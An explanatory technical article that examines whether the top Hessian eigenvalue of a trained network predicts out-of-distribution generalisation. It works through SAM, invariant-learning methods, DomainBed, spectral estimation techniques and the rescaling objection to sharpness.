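# Does the top Hessian eigenvalue predict out-of-distribution generalisation? Sharpness-aware and invariant-learning methods examined

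## What are the top Hessian eigenvalue and out-of-distribution generalisation?

The top Hessian eigenvalue roughly measures how steeply a neural network's training loss climbs after a small change to its final weights in the worst possible direction. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a trained network's ability to keep giving right answers when the data come from a different source than the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs or scans from a new hospital.

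*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports cases in which sharper networks did better on OOD data. Many machine-learning researchers instead expect a network with a small top eigenvalue, which sits in a "flat minimum", to cope better when the data change. The paper lists several others that imply or conjecture that flatter networks generalise better, either to ordinary test data or to OOD data.

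### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. The training loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. For a network with only two weights, we can picture the loss as a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting.

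The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, one per weight. At the bottom of a valley every slope is zero, whether the valley is narrow or broad. Second derivatives show the difference because they measure how quickly the slopes change. The Hessian is the square table of all the second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes.

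The loss L(w₁, w₂) = 3w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + 3w₂² has its minimum, zero, at (0, 0). Its gradient is (6w₁ + 4w₂, 4w₁ + 6w₂), and its Hessian has the rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Multiplying this Hessian by (1, 1) gives (10, 10), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The top eigenvalue, written λmax, is therefore 10.

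A step of length 0.1 from the minimum along (1, 1) moves each weight by about 0.071 and raises the loss to 0.05, the highest loss that a step of this length can reach in any direction. A step of the same length along (1, −1) raises it only to 0.01, and moving w₁ alone raises it to 0.03.

The general rule is that a step of length r along the top eigenvector raises the loss by about r²λmax/2, which here is 0.01 × 10 / 2 = 0.05. The reasoning is short. Along any straight line the loss is approximately its starting value, plus r times the slope, plus r²/2 times the curvature in that direction. At a minimum the slope is zero, and along an eigenvector the curvature equals the eigenvalue. Every other direction is a mixture of eigenvectors, and its curvature is a weighted average of their eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest. (Moving w₁ alone mixes the two eigenvectors equally: the average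 of 10 and 2 is 6, and 0.01 × 6 / 2 = 0.03.)

The rule is exact for the quadratic loss above, but for a real network it holds only for small steps from a point where the gradient is close to zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive a version that scales each weight's perturbation to the weight's size. At a point with zero gradient that is not a local maximum, the largest rise in loss within radius ρ is ρ²/2 times the top eigenvalue of a correspondingly rescaled Hessian, with an error of order ρ³. Where the gradient is not zero, it dominates the rise when the radius is small. Training often stops before the gradient has vanished, and λmax alone is then a poor measure of how much the loss can rise nearby.

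Sharpness is the broader term for how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed, and flatness is its opposite. λmax measures sharpness in the worst direction. Averaging over random directions instead gives a measure that depends on the full spectrum of eigenvalues. A network with a million weights, a few large eigenvalues and the rest near zero is sharp by the worst-case measure and almost flat by the average one.

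### From flat minima to sharpness-aware minimisation

Interest in flatness goes back to the 1990s. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed a training algorithm that uses second derivatives to search for flat minima and needs computation of the same order as ordinary training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings over which the error hardly changes. They prefer such regions because of description length, the idea that among models that fit the data, the best choice is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. In a flat region, a weight can be rounded from 0.7213 to 0.7 without harm, so the network needs fewer digits. A network that is simpler in this sense should overfit less, meaning that less of its training accuracy should come from chance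 patterns in the training sample.

The idea regained prominence through a practical puzzle about batch size, the number of training examples used for each update of the weights. Engineers wanted large batches so they could spread the work over many processors, but networks trained that way did worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six network configurations on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. A deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, reached over 99% training accuracy with both batch sizes, but its test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones.

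Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss they could find, because the eigenvalues required too much computation. The resulting measure is related to λmax when the box is small. For the CIFAR-100 network, it was about 13 after small-batch training and about 422 after large-batch training. The sharp minima were steep along only a small part of the space, around 5% in their example, and nearly flat elsewhere.

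In these experiments, minima were sharper and test accuracy was worse when the batch was larger, but the experiments do not show that sharpness caused the drop in accuracy. The same paper also gives some evidence against that explanation. In preliminary runs, Keskar and colleagues found that several remedies for large-batch training, including data augmentation, narrowed the accuracy gap even though the minima stayed relatively sharp.

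Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. SAM trains for flatness by minimising the loss at an adversarially perturbed point near the current weights. On CIFAR-10, it cut the test error of one well-tuned network from 2.2% to 1.6%, and in a separate run λmax ended near 1 with SAM and at about 24 without it.

All of this work concerned unseen data from the same source as the training data, and the bound that Foret and colleagues use to motivate SAM assumes this too. Researchers extended the idea to data from a different source by analogy. If a change in the data shifts the loss surface a little, a network in a broad basin should still have a low loss.

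### Domains, shifts and spurious features

A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as the photographs from one camera or the patients of one clinic. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. OOD accuracy is the share of a network's answers that are correct on data from a distribution it was not trained on.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. The two can occur together. Replacing photographs of dogs with drawings is mostly covariate shift, since a drawn dog is still labelled a dog.

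Shifts do the most damage when a network has learned a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training domains but not in the test domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the usual example, a thought experiment about classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can reach a low training loss by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

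Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, Colored MNIST, that reproduces this problem under full control. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits:

1. Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random draw flips that label with probability 25%, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time at best.
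3. Each image then gets a colour, red or green, that agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain.

A rule based only on colour would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training produced something close to this rule, with 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, well below the 50% expected by chance. Arjovsky and colleagues' method reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test domain. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

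The example also shows why a link between λmax and OOD accuracy is far from obvious. The training Hessian is computed from the training images alone, and in those images colour predicts the label better than shape does. Nothing in the definition of λmax favours a network that uses shape over one that uses colour.

Four training methods recur in the debate. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, pools the data from all training domains and minimises the average loss. SAM changes the point at which the loss is evaluated and does not distinguish between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimises the average loss plus a penalty on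 the variance of the loss across training domains.

The V-REx paper describes its aim as flattening a "risk plane", where flatness refers to how the loss changes as the data distribution changes, with the weights held fixed. This can be confused with flatness in the Hessian sense, which is about how the loss changes as the weights move on fixed data.

### DomainBed

Until 2020, researchers tested such methods on different datasets, with different networks and tuning procedures, so their published results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common benchmark of seven image-classification datasets.

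| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, real-world pictures | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real pictures, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |
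| Rotated MNIST | digits turned by six different angles | 70,000 | 10 |
| Colored MNIST | three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |

The procedure is to hide one domain, train on the others, measure accuracy on the hidden one, and repeat this for each domain. For each method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They ran the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

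No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets and IRM averaged 66.0%. The best of the eight specialised methods, CORAL, which matches the statistics of the network's internal features across domains, averaged 67.2%. Their ERM networks also beat the best earlier published averages on four of the datasets, for instance 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain this improvement, and say that the other methods might also benefit from these changes.

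How the settings were chosen mattered a great deal, most clearly on Colored MNIST. On the domain with the reversed colours, ERM and IRM both scored about 10% when the settings were chosen using images from the training domains. When they were chosen using images from the test domain, ERM scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. A network that relies on colour scores well on held-back training images, so choosing on those images presumably rejects the settings at which IRM works. Choosing on the test domain does not solve this, because in real use nobody has labelled data from it, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard it as valid benchmarking. Any study that selects models using the test domain, including a study of flatness, will report better results than it should.

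The nine methods in the original 2020 comparison included neither SAM nor V-REx, so it doesn't show whether seeking flat minima helps. Later papers have reported gains over ERM on the same benchmark, some using methods that seek flat minima. "Nothing beats ERM" is therefore no longer a fair summary of the field, but new methods should still be compared with an ERM baseline tuned with equal care.

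### Three claims under one phrase

"Flatness predicts OOD generalisation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The claim that sharpness predicts OOD generalisation can mean that the two are correlated, so that across many trained networks, those with lower sharpness tend to have higher OOD accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues call a version of this, for generalisation at large, the strong hypothesis. They test it with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between two measures that runs from −1 to 1. It is the share of network pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. They compare only networks with the same architecture and measure sharpness on the same training points, because changing either would change the loss surface itself.

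Prediction can also mean that the flattest networks are guaranteed to generalise well, whatever the others do. This is the weak hypothesis of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Flatness would then be sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. Suppose the ten flattest of a hundred networks all do well on a new domain, while the other ninety do well or badly with no pattern. The guarantee holds, but the overall correlation between sharpness and generalisation is weak. A single very flat network that fails on the new domain would count against the guarantee but barely change the correlation across all hundred.

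The most important claim for someone training a network is that lowering λmax, with everything else held fixed, raises OOD accuracy. A correlation cannot establish this causal claim, because a third factor may drive both quantities. Training settings such as the learning rate are a plausible candidate. In experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, sharpness correlated with these settings, which were associated with better generalisation in some set-ups and worse in others. Training with SAM comes closer to testing the causal claim because it intervenes on sharpness directly. But SAM also changes every weight update, and possibly which features the network learns, so a gain in OOD accuracy under SAM does not by itself show that lower curvature caused it.

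## How are the top eigenvalue and the spread of the spectrum measured?

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has ten million rows and columns. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take 400 terabytes, and the time needed to compute all its eigenvalues exactly grows with the cube of the number of rows. Researchers therefore use methods that need only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector, which a computer can calculate without computing the matrix's individual entries.

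### Hessian-vector products

To multiply the Hessian H by a vector v, the computer first takes the dot product of the gradient g with v, which gives a single number. It then differentiates that number with respect to every weight. Because v is held constant, the result is Hv.

The two-weight loss from the previous section has gradient g = (6w₁ + 4w₂, 4w₁ + 6w₂). With v = (1, 0), g·v is 6w₁ + 4w₂. Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 6 and 4, which form the first column of the Hessian.

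Computing one Hessian-vector product takes the same amount of computation as one backpropagation, the routine that computes the gradient during training, according to Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) in *PyHessian*. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) describes the computation as proportional to the number of training examples times the number of weights. A method that is easier to program but less exact computes the gradient at two points slightly to either side of the current weights along v, then divides the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) analyses how this method's error affects the estimated eigenvalues.

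### Power iteration for λmax

Power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. The estimate of λmax at each step is v·Hv, the curvature along the current vector v. In the two-weight example, starting from (1, 0) gives successive estimates of 6, 9.69 and 9.99, close to the true value of 10.

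Each step requires one Hessian-vector product. Convergence is fast here because the other eigenvalue is only 2, so each step cuts the error to about a twenty-fifth of its previous size. If the two eigenvalues were 10 and 9, each step would remove only about a fifth of the error. Once the method has found the top eigenvector, it can remove that direction and find the next one.

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which may be negative. This happens at the very start of training, when large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum. The usual remedy is to run power iteration on H + cI, with c large enough to make every eigenvalue positive, and then subtract c from the result.

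### Hutchinson's estimate of the trace

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Hutchinson's method estimates it by averaging v·Hv over many vectors v whose entries are set to +1 or −1 by coin toss. The diagonal entries count in full because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, while the off-diagonal entries get random signs and cancel on average. In the two-weight example, v = (1, 1) gives 20 and v = (1, −1) gives 4, and their average is the trace, 12.

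The same products also give the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average squared length of Hv. Here the two squared lengths are 200 and 8, and their average is 104, or 10² + 2². Each random vector requires one Hessian-vector product, and halving the error takes about four times as many vectors.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature for the whole spectrum

Neither λmax nor the trace shows how the eigenvalues are distributed. For this, researchers estimate the eigenvalue density, a smoothed histogram of the spectrum. The standard method is stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, adapted to large networks:

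1. Draw a random starting vector.
2. Run m steps of the Lanczos algorithm. Each step multiplies the latest vector by the Hessian, subtracts whatever lies along the earlier vectors and rescales the rest to length 1. The output is a small m × m matrix that describes how the Hessian acts on these m directions.
3. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the small matrix, which is easy. Its eigenvalues give m positions on the number line. The squared first entry of each eigenvector gives the weight of that position.
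4. Put a narrow bell curve at each position, scale it by its weight and add the curves together.
5. Repeat from k random starting vectors and average.

The method works because a random vector overlaps about equally, on average, with every eigenvector, so it samples the spectrum fairly. The m positions and weights exactly reproduce the average over that sample of any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1, and a polynomial of high enough degree closely approximates a bell curve.

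Ghorbani and colleagues checked this on a network of 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation. They used 90 Lanczos steps and bell curves with a variance of 10⁻⁵. The area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. The bell curves have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the estimated curve cannot separate eigenvalues much closer together than this.

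The computation takes m × k Hessian-vector products, or 900 for 90 steps and ten starting vectors. For an 18-layer ResNet, a common image network, on the more than one million images of ImageNet, the run from a single starting vector took about half as long as training the network. Rounding errors also make the Lanczos vectors drift away from being perpendicular, and the algorithm then returns false copies, known as "ghosts", of eigenvalues it has already found. Both Ghorbani and colleagues and *Flatness is a False Friend* prevent this by making the vectors perpendicular again at every step, which requires keeping all of them in memory.

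The PyHessian package by Yao and colleagues offers all three methods. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) includes a short script that uses the package to produce a density plot. The script uses a logarithmic vertical axis, since a few outliers among millions of eigenvalues would be invisible on a linear one.

### The spectrum of a trained classifier

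Nearly all Hessian eigenvalues of a trained classifier are close to zero, with a few large outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier work by Sagun and colleagues, who found roughly one fewer outlier than the number of classes in small two-layer networks. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there would be about nine outliers, the largest being λmax. Ghorbani and colleagues found that many, but not all, of the earlier observations held in networks with more than ten million weights.

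The outliers depend strongly on batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance over the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large isolated eigenvalues appeared early in networks trained without it, and the gradient concentrated in their directions. Both effects were almost absent in networks trained with it. Yao and colleagues found that the effect on the overall spectrum varies with depth. Removing batch normalisation from a 20-layer ResNet made the spectrum flatter, while removing it from 32- and 38-layer versions led to sharper minima. A difference in λmax between two architectures may therefore have little to do with how well either network has learned.

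Some eigenvalues are negative, which means the loss curves downwards in those directions. The large negative ones disappear within the first 1% of training steps, according to Ghorbani and colleagues. Small ones usually remain, because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum.

### Measures of size and measures of spread

Several measures can summarise a spectrum in a single number. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both measure total curvature and double if every eigenvalue doubles.

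The participation ratio measures how evenly the curvature is spread. It is the squared trace divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k, so we can read it as the effective number of curved directions. It does not change if every eigenvalue doubles.

Rényi sharpness, from Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, also measures unevenness. It divides each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the resulting shares pᵢ add up to 1, and then takes the negative of their Rényi entropy:

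−H_α = −(1 / (1 − α)) · log(Σ pᵢ^α)

The entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, so low Rényi sharpness means an even spectrum. The user chooses the order α, which can be any positive number other than 1. Raising α shifts influence from the small eigenvalues to the largest ones. At α = 2, Rényi sharpness is minus the logarithm of the participation ratio.

Two hypothetical networks with 100 weights each show how much these measures can differ. Spectrum A has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of 0.1. Spectrum B has 20 eigenvalues of 5 and 80 of zero.

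| Measure | Spectrum A | Spectrum B | Flatter or more even |
|---|---|---|---|
| λmax | 10 | 5 | B |
| Trace | 19.9 | 100 | A |
| Frobenius norm | 10.0 | 22.4 | A |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 20 | B |
| Rényi sharpness, α = 0.5 | −4.1 | −3.0 | A |
| Rényi sharpness, α = 1.5 | −1.9 | −3.0 | B |

B is flatter by λmax because its steepest direction is half as steep as A's, but A is flatter by the trace because a random step raises its loss much less on average. The result for Rényi sharpness depends on α. At α = 0.5, A's 99 small eigenvalues contribute heavily and make its spectrum look even, while at α = 1.5 its single large eigenvalue dominates.

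### What the Rényi-sharpness experiments found

Zhang and colleagues argue that λmax reflects only the top of the spectrum, that the trace mainly reflects the middle, and that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser within each task. They then computed Kendall's τ between each sharpness measure and the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss.

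Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly and consistently with the gap than the other measures compared, which included the trace, the sharpness that SAM minimises and an adaptive version of it. The result also held for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and for 72 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The comparison did not include λmax, although SAM's sharpness is closely related to it near a minimum.

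Zhang and colleagues tried a long list of values for α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which weakens this result. They gave the two SAM-type measures a similar advantage by searching over 13 perturbation sizes, but the trace has no setting to tune. They also offer a rule that uses the shape of the spectrum to predict whether the best α is below or above 1, and the rule was right in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A stricter test would be to fix α by this rule in advance and apply it to new networks.

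The theory behind the measure also has a weak point. One of the two generalisation bounds that Zhang and colleagues prove depends on the Hessian through the logarithm of its determinant (the product of its eigenvalues). They then remove the trace from this quantity and replace what is left with Rényi sharpness, which is at least as large. In their own results for whole networks, a larger determinant goes with a smaller gap on all six tasks, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.61, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the bound explained the experiments.

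Zhang and colleagues also built a training method, RSAM, on the idea. On TinyImageNet it reached 63.3% test accuracy, compared with 60.7% for SAM and 62.6% for SAM's adaptive version. On the CIFAR datasets its lead over the best competitor was mostly a few tenths of a point. RSAM replaces the Hessian with squared gradients to save time, so its gains are only indirect evidence about the spectrum. All of these experiments used test data from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether an even spectrum goes with higher OOD accuracy.

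### A closed-form upper bound on λmax

The methods above produce a number but no formula that shows what makes λmax large. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, derive an upper limit that can be written out in full. It rests on an inequality from 1980:

λmax ≤ μ + √(D − 1) · σ

D is the number of weights, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. μ and σ can be calculated from the traces of H and H², without finding each eigenvalue. Omae and colleagues express the two traces in terms of the weights and the training inputs for three-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. For these networks, the bound therefore depends on the size of the weights, the number of hidden units and how close to perpendicular the training inputs are to one another.

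The bound is exact when one eigenvalue is positive and all the others are zero. It is also exact for spectrum A, where it gives 10. For spectrum B it gives 20.9, more than four times the true value of 5, so the bound ranks the two networks in the opposite order from λmax. When the mean eigenvalue is small, the bound is close to the Frobenius norm, so it measures total curvature more than curvature in the steepest direction.

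Omae and colleagues tested the bound on small networks whose Hessian has only 13 rows. The bound stayed close to λmax, and the 36 solutions with the highest bounds had a lower median test score than the other 317, and their scores varied much more. This is a useful check of the algebra but weak evidence about large networks, whose many outlying eigenvalues could make the bound much looser.

### Landscaper and the wider loss surface

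All of these measures describe the surface at a single point. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that also covers points further away. The package computes the loss at every point on a grid whose axes are the top Hessian eigenvectors, usually two to five of them. From these losses it calculates the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD), which is the average height from the bottom of each valley to the lowest pass into a neighbouring valley, weighted by the size of the valley. A low SMAD indicates a smooth surface.

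SMAD and local curvature can move in opposite directions. Between 20,000 and 40,000 steps of training a BERT language model, SMAD fell while the trace rose, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the network settling into a steeper but simpler valley. They also report that SMAD, computed from training-distribution data alone, strongly predicted OOD performance in a chemistry task on catalyst selectivity. This result is only weak evidence about λmax, because it comes from one specialised task and SMAD uses the Hessian only to choose the directions.

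In the same paper, Chen and colleagues list the Hessian trace for two networks trained on ten molecular properties, and associate smaller values with smoother surfaces and better accuracy. But ten of the 20 traces are negative, one of them −8,610.65, and a large negative trace does not indicate a flat surface. Either downward curvature outweighs upward curvature, so the network is not at a minimum, or the random estimate is too noisy to use.

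### Choices that change the number

Two researchers can measure λmax on the same network and get very different values. One reason is that Omae and colleagues sum the loss over the training examples, while most other researchers average it. With 1,000 examples, summing gives a λmax 1,000 times as large as averaging does.

The measured λmax also depends on which data are used to compute the Hessian. Suppose that one domain's Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0, and that a second domain's has the same eigenvalues with the two directions swapped. Each domain has a λmax of 10, but averaging the two Hessians gives 5 in every direction, so the pooled loss has half the λmax of either domain. For methods that add a penalty to the loss, λmax also depends on whether the Hessian is computed with or without the penalty.

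Most studies use a subset of the training data to save time. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 or 2,000 images, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) also used a subset to compute λmax in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. Random subsets overestimate λmax on average. The direction of highest curvature in the full loss has the same curvature on average in a random subset, but each subset may have another direction with even higher curvature. Using a random subset does not bias the trace.

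Measurements also differ in whether they use data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images. Zhang and colleagues trained with augmentation but switched it off to measure sharpness. Leaving it on measures the sharpness of a loss closer to the one that training minimised, but the random changes must then be held fixed so that the Hessian stays the same from one multiplication to the next.

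A network with batch normalisation has different Hessians in training and evaluation mode, because the two modes give different loss functions of the same weights. In training mode, the network's output for an image depends on the other images in the batch, so Ghorbani and colleagues define the loss batch by batch. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored averages instead. The two modes also respond differently to rescaling of the weights, which can change λmax without changing any prediction.

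The point at which training stops can matter more than any of these. In Omae and colleagues' formulas, the curvature with respect to the output weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a class. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.999 while the hidden units' signals stay the same, p(1 − p) falls to about a ninetieth of its value. A network can therefore look much flatter just because it has become more confident. Kaur and colleagues reduce this problem by training every network to 99% training accuracy, although networks with equal accuracy can still differ in confidence.

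The learning rate also directly affects λmax. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. Kaur and colleagues found that λmax ended close to this limit in large-batch training. The limit is 40 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 400 at a rate of 0.005. In such runs, the measured λmax largely reflects the chosen learning rate.

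## Can the top eigenvalue change while the model's predictions stay the same?

Yes, because many settings of a network's weights produce the same output for every input, and λmax can differ enormously between them. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to make the best-known objection to flatness as an explanation for generalisation.

### The rescaling argument

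Consider a network with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = abx. If the correct output is always x and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, which is zero whenever ab = 1. At those points the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²) and eigenvalues a² + b² and 0.

At (1, 1), λmax is 2. At (10, 0.1), it is 100.01. A step of length 0.1 from the second point can set b to zero, which makes the output zero for every input and raises the loss to 0.5. A step of the same length from (1, 1) raises the loss to at most about 0.011. But both networks compute f(x) = x, so they have the same accuracy on data from any domain.

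Dinh and colleagues prove a general version for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's predictions unchanged. This rescaling divides the Hessian entries for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by α². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can therefore be rescaled to make λmax as large as we like without changing the predictions. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each hidden unit can be rescaled independently, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 free scaling factors.

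Other measures of flatness have similar problems. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deeper network can enlarge most of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues at once when the smallest layer has few weights. The number of non-zero eigenvalues left out is at most the number of weights in that layer. They interpret Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. By that definition, every minimum of a ReLU network is infinitely flat. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a counterexample for one version of Keskar and colleagues' measure, which uses the highest loss found only within a random subspace.

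In the two-weight example, rescaling can increase λmax without limit but cannot reduce it below 2. Normalisation layers can remove this lower limit. Weight normalisation, for example, uses only the direction of a weight vector and learns its length as a separate number. Multiplying the vector by 10 therefore leaves every output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to that vector by 100.

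The argument refutes the simplest causal claim, that lowering λmax by itself improves OOD accuracy. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) cuts λmax fiftyfold but cannot change OOD accuracy, so any benefit must depend on how training lowers λmax. The argument does not refute the correlation claim, which concerns only the networks that training produces.

Dinh and colleagues also consider replacing the weights with different variables. Suppose a loss has two minima with equal curvature, at w = 1 and w = 8, and we write w = η³. The curvature with respect to η is 9 times the original at the first minimum and 144 times at the second, so the second now looks 16 times as sharp as the first. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the variables in advance, but the measured flatness then depends on that choice as well as on the network.

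### Does ordinary training reach such points?

The usual reply is that training does not, in practice, end at points like (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues themselves accept that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

The limit on λmax described in the previous section supports this reply. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, which rules out (10, 0.1) but allows (1, 1). However, the same limit can make λmax mainly reflect the learning rate, as in Kaur and colleagues' large-batch runs.

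Training also preserves smaller imbalances. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, because a² and b² change at the same rate. If this difference is c, the final λmax is √(c² + 4). Training from (0.1, 0) ends with a λmax of 2.00, and training from (2, 0) ends with 4.47, although both runs learn f(x) = x. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, reduces the imbalance at a rate that depends on the strength of the decay.

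The reply is therefore convincing for hundredfold differences in the top eigenvalue but much weaker for two- or threefold differences. Varying the initialisation, learning rate or weight decay can produce these smaller differences between networks with nearly the same function.

### Adaptive sharpness

Andriushchenko and colleagues credit Kwon and colleagues (2021) with the most widely used remedy, adaptive sharpness. Ordinary worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all perturbations δ of length at most ρ. The elementwise adaptive version measures each weight's perturbation as a fraction of that weight:

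√(Σ (δᵢ/|wᵢ|)²) ≤ ρ

With δᵢ = |wᵢ|γᵢ, the constraint becomes a limit of ρ on the length of γ. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, the change in loss for small perturbations is approximately

Σ gᵢ|wᵢ|γᵢ + ½ Σ γᵢ H̃ᵢⱼ γⱼ, where H̃ᵢⱼ = Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|

At a minimum of the loss, the first sum (the gradient term) is zero, so the largest rise in the loss is ρ²/2 times the top eigenvalue of H̃, as stated earlier. Where the rescaled gradient, with entries gᵢ|wᵢ|, is not zero, the largest rise is instead about ρ times its length. The average-case version draws each weight's perturbation from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. The gradient term then averages to zero everywhere, which leaves ρ²/2 times the trace of H̃.

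In the two-weight example, H̃ has the rows (a²b², |ab|) and (|ab|, a²b²) wherever ab = 1. All four entries are 1, so the top eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

The invariance holds because the permitted perturbations scale with the weights. A 10% change in a is 1 at (10, 0.1) and 0.1 at (1, 1), but it changes the product ab by 0.1 at both points. Perturbations within the limit ρ therefore produce the same set of functions from either network. The same reasoning applies to any rescaling of individual weights that leaves the network's function unchanged.

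### Symmetries in ResNets and transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which symmetries of modern networks have this form. In a ResNet, the weights of a convolution followed by batch normalisation can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the predictions, because the normalisation removes the scale. One can also multiply batch normalisation's scale and shift parameters by α and divide the weights of the next convolution by α. Neither change affects adaptive sharpness.

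Vision transformers have similar symmetries around their normalisation layers, and between the query and key matrices of self-attention, the operation that lets one part of an image influence another. Andriushchenko and colleagues also include the linear layers on either side of a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but this symmetry is only approximate. Doubling a GELU's input from 1 to 2 and halving its output gives 0.98 instead of the original 0.84, so rescaling the layers changes the network's function somewhat.

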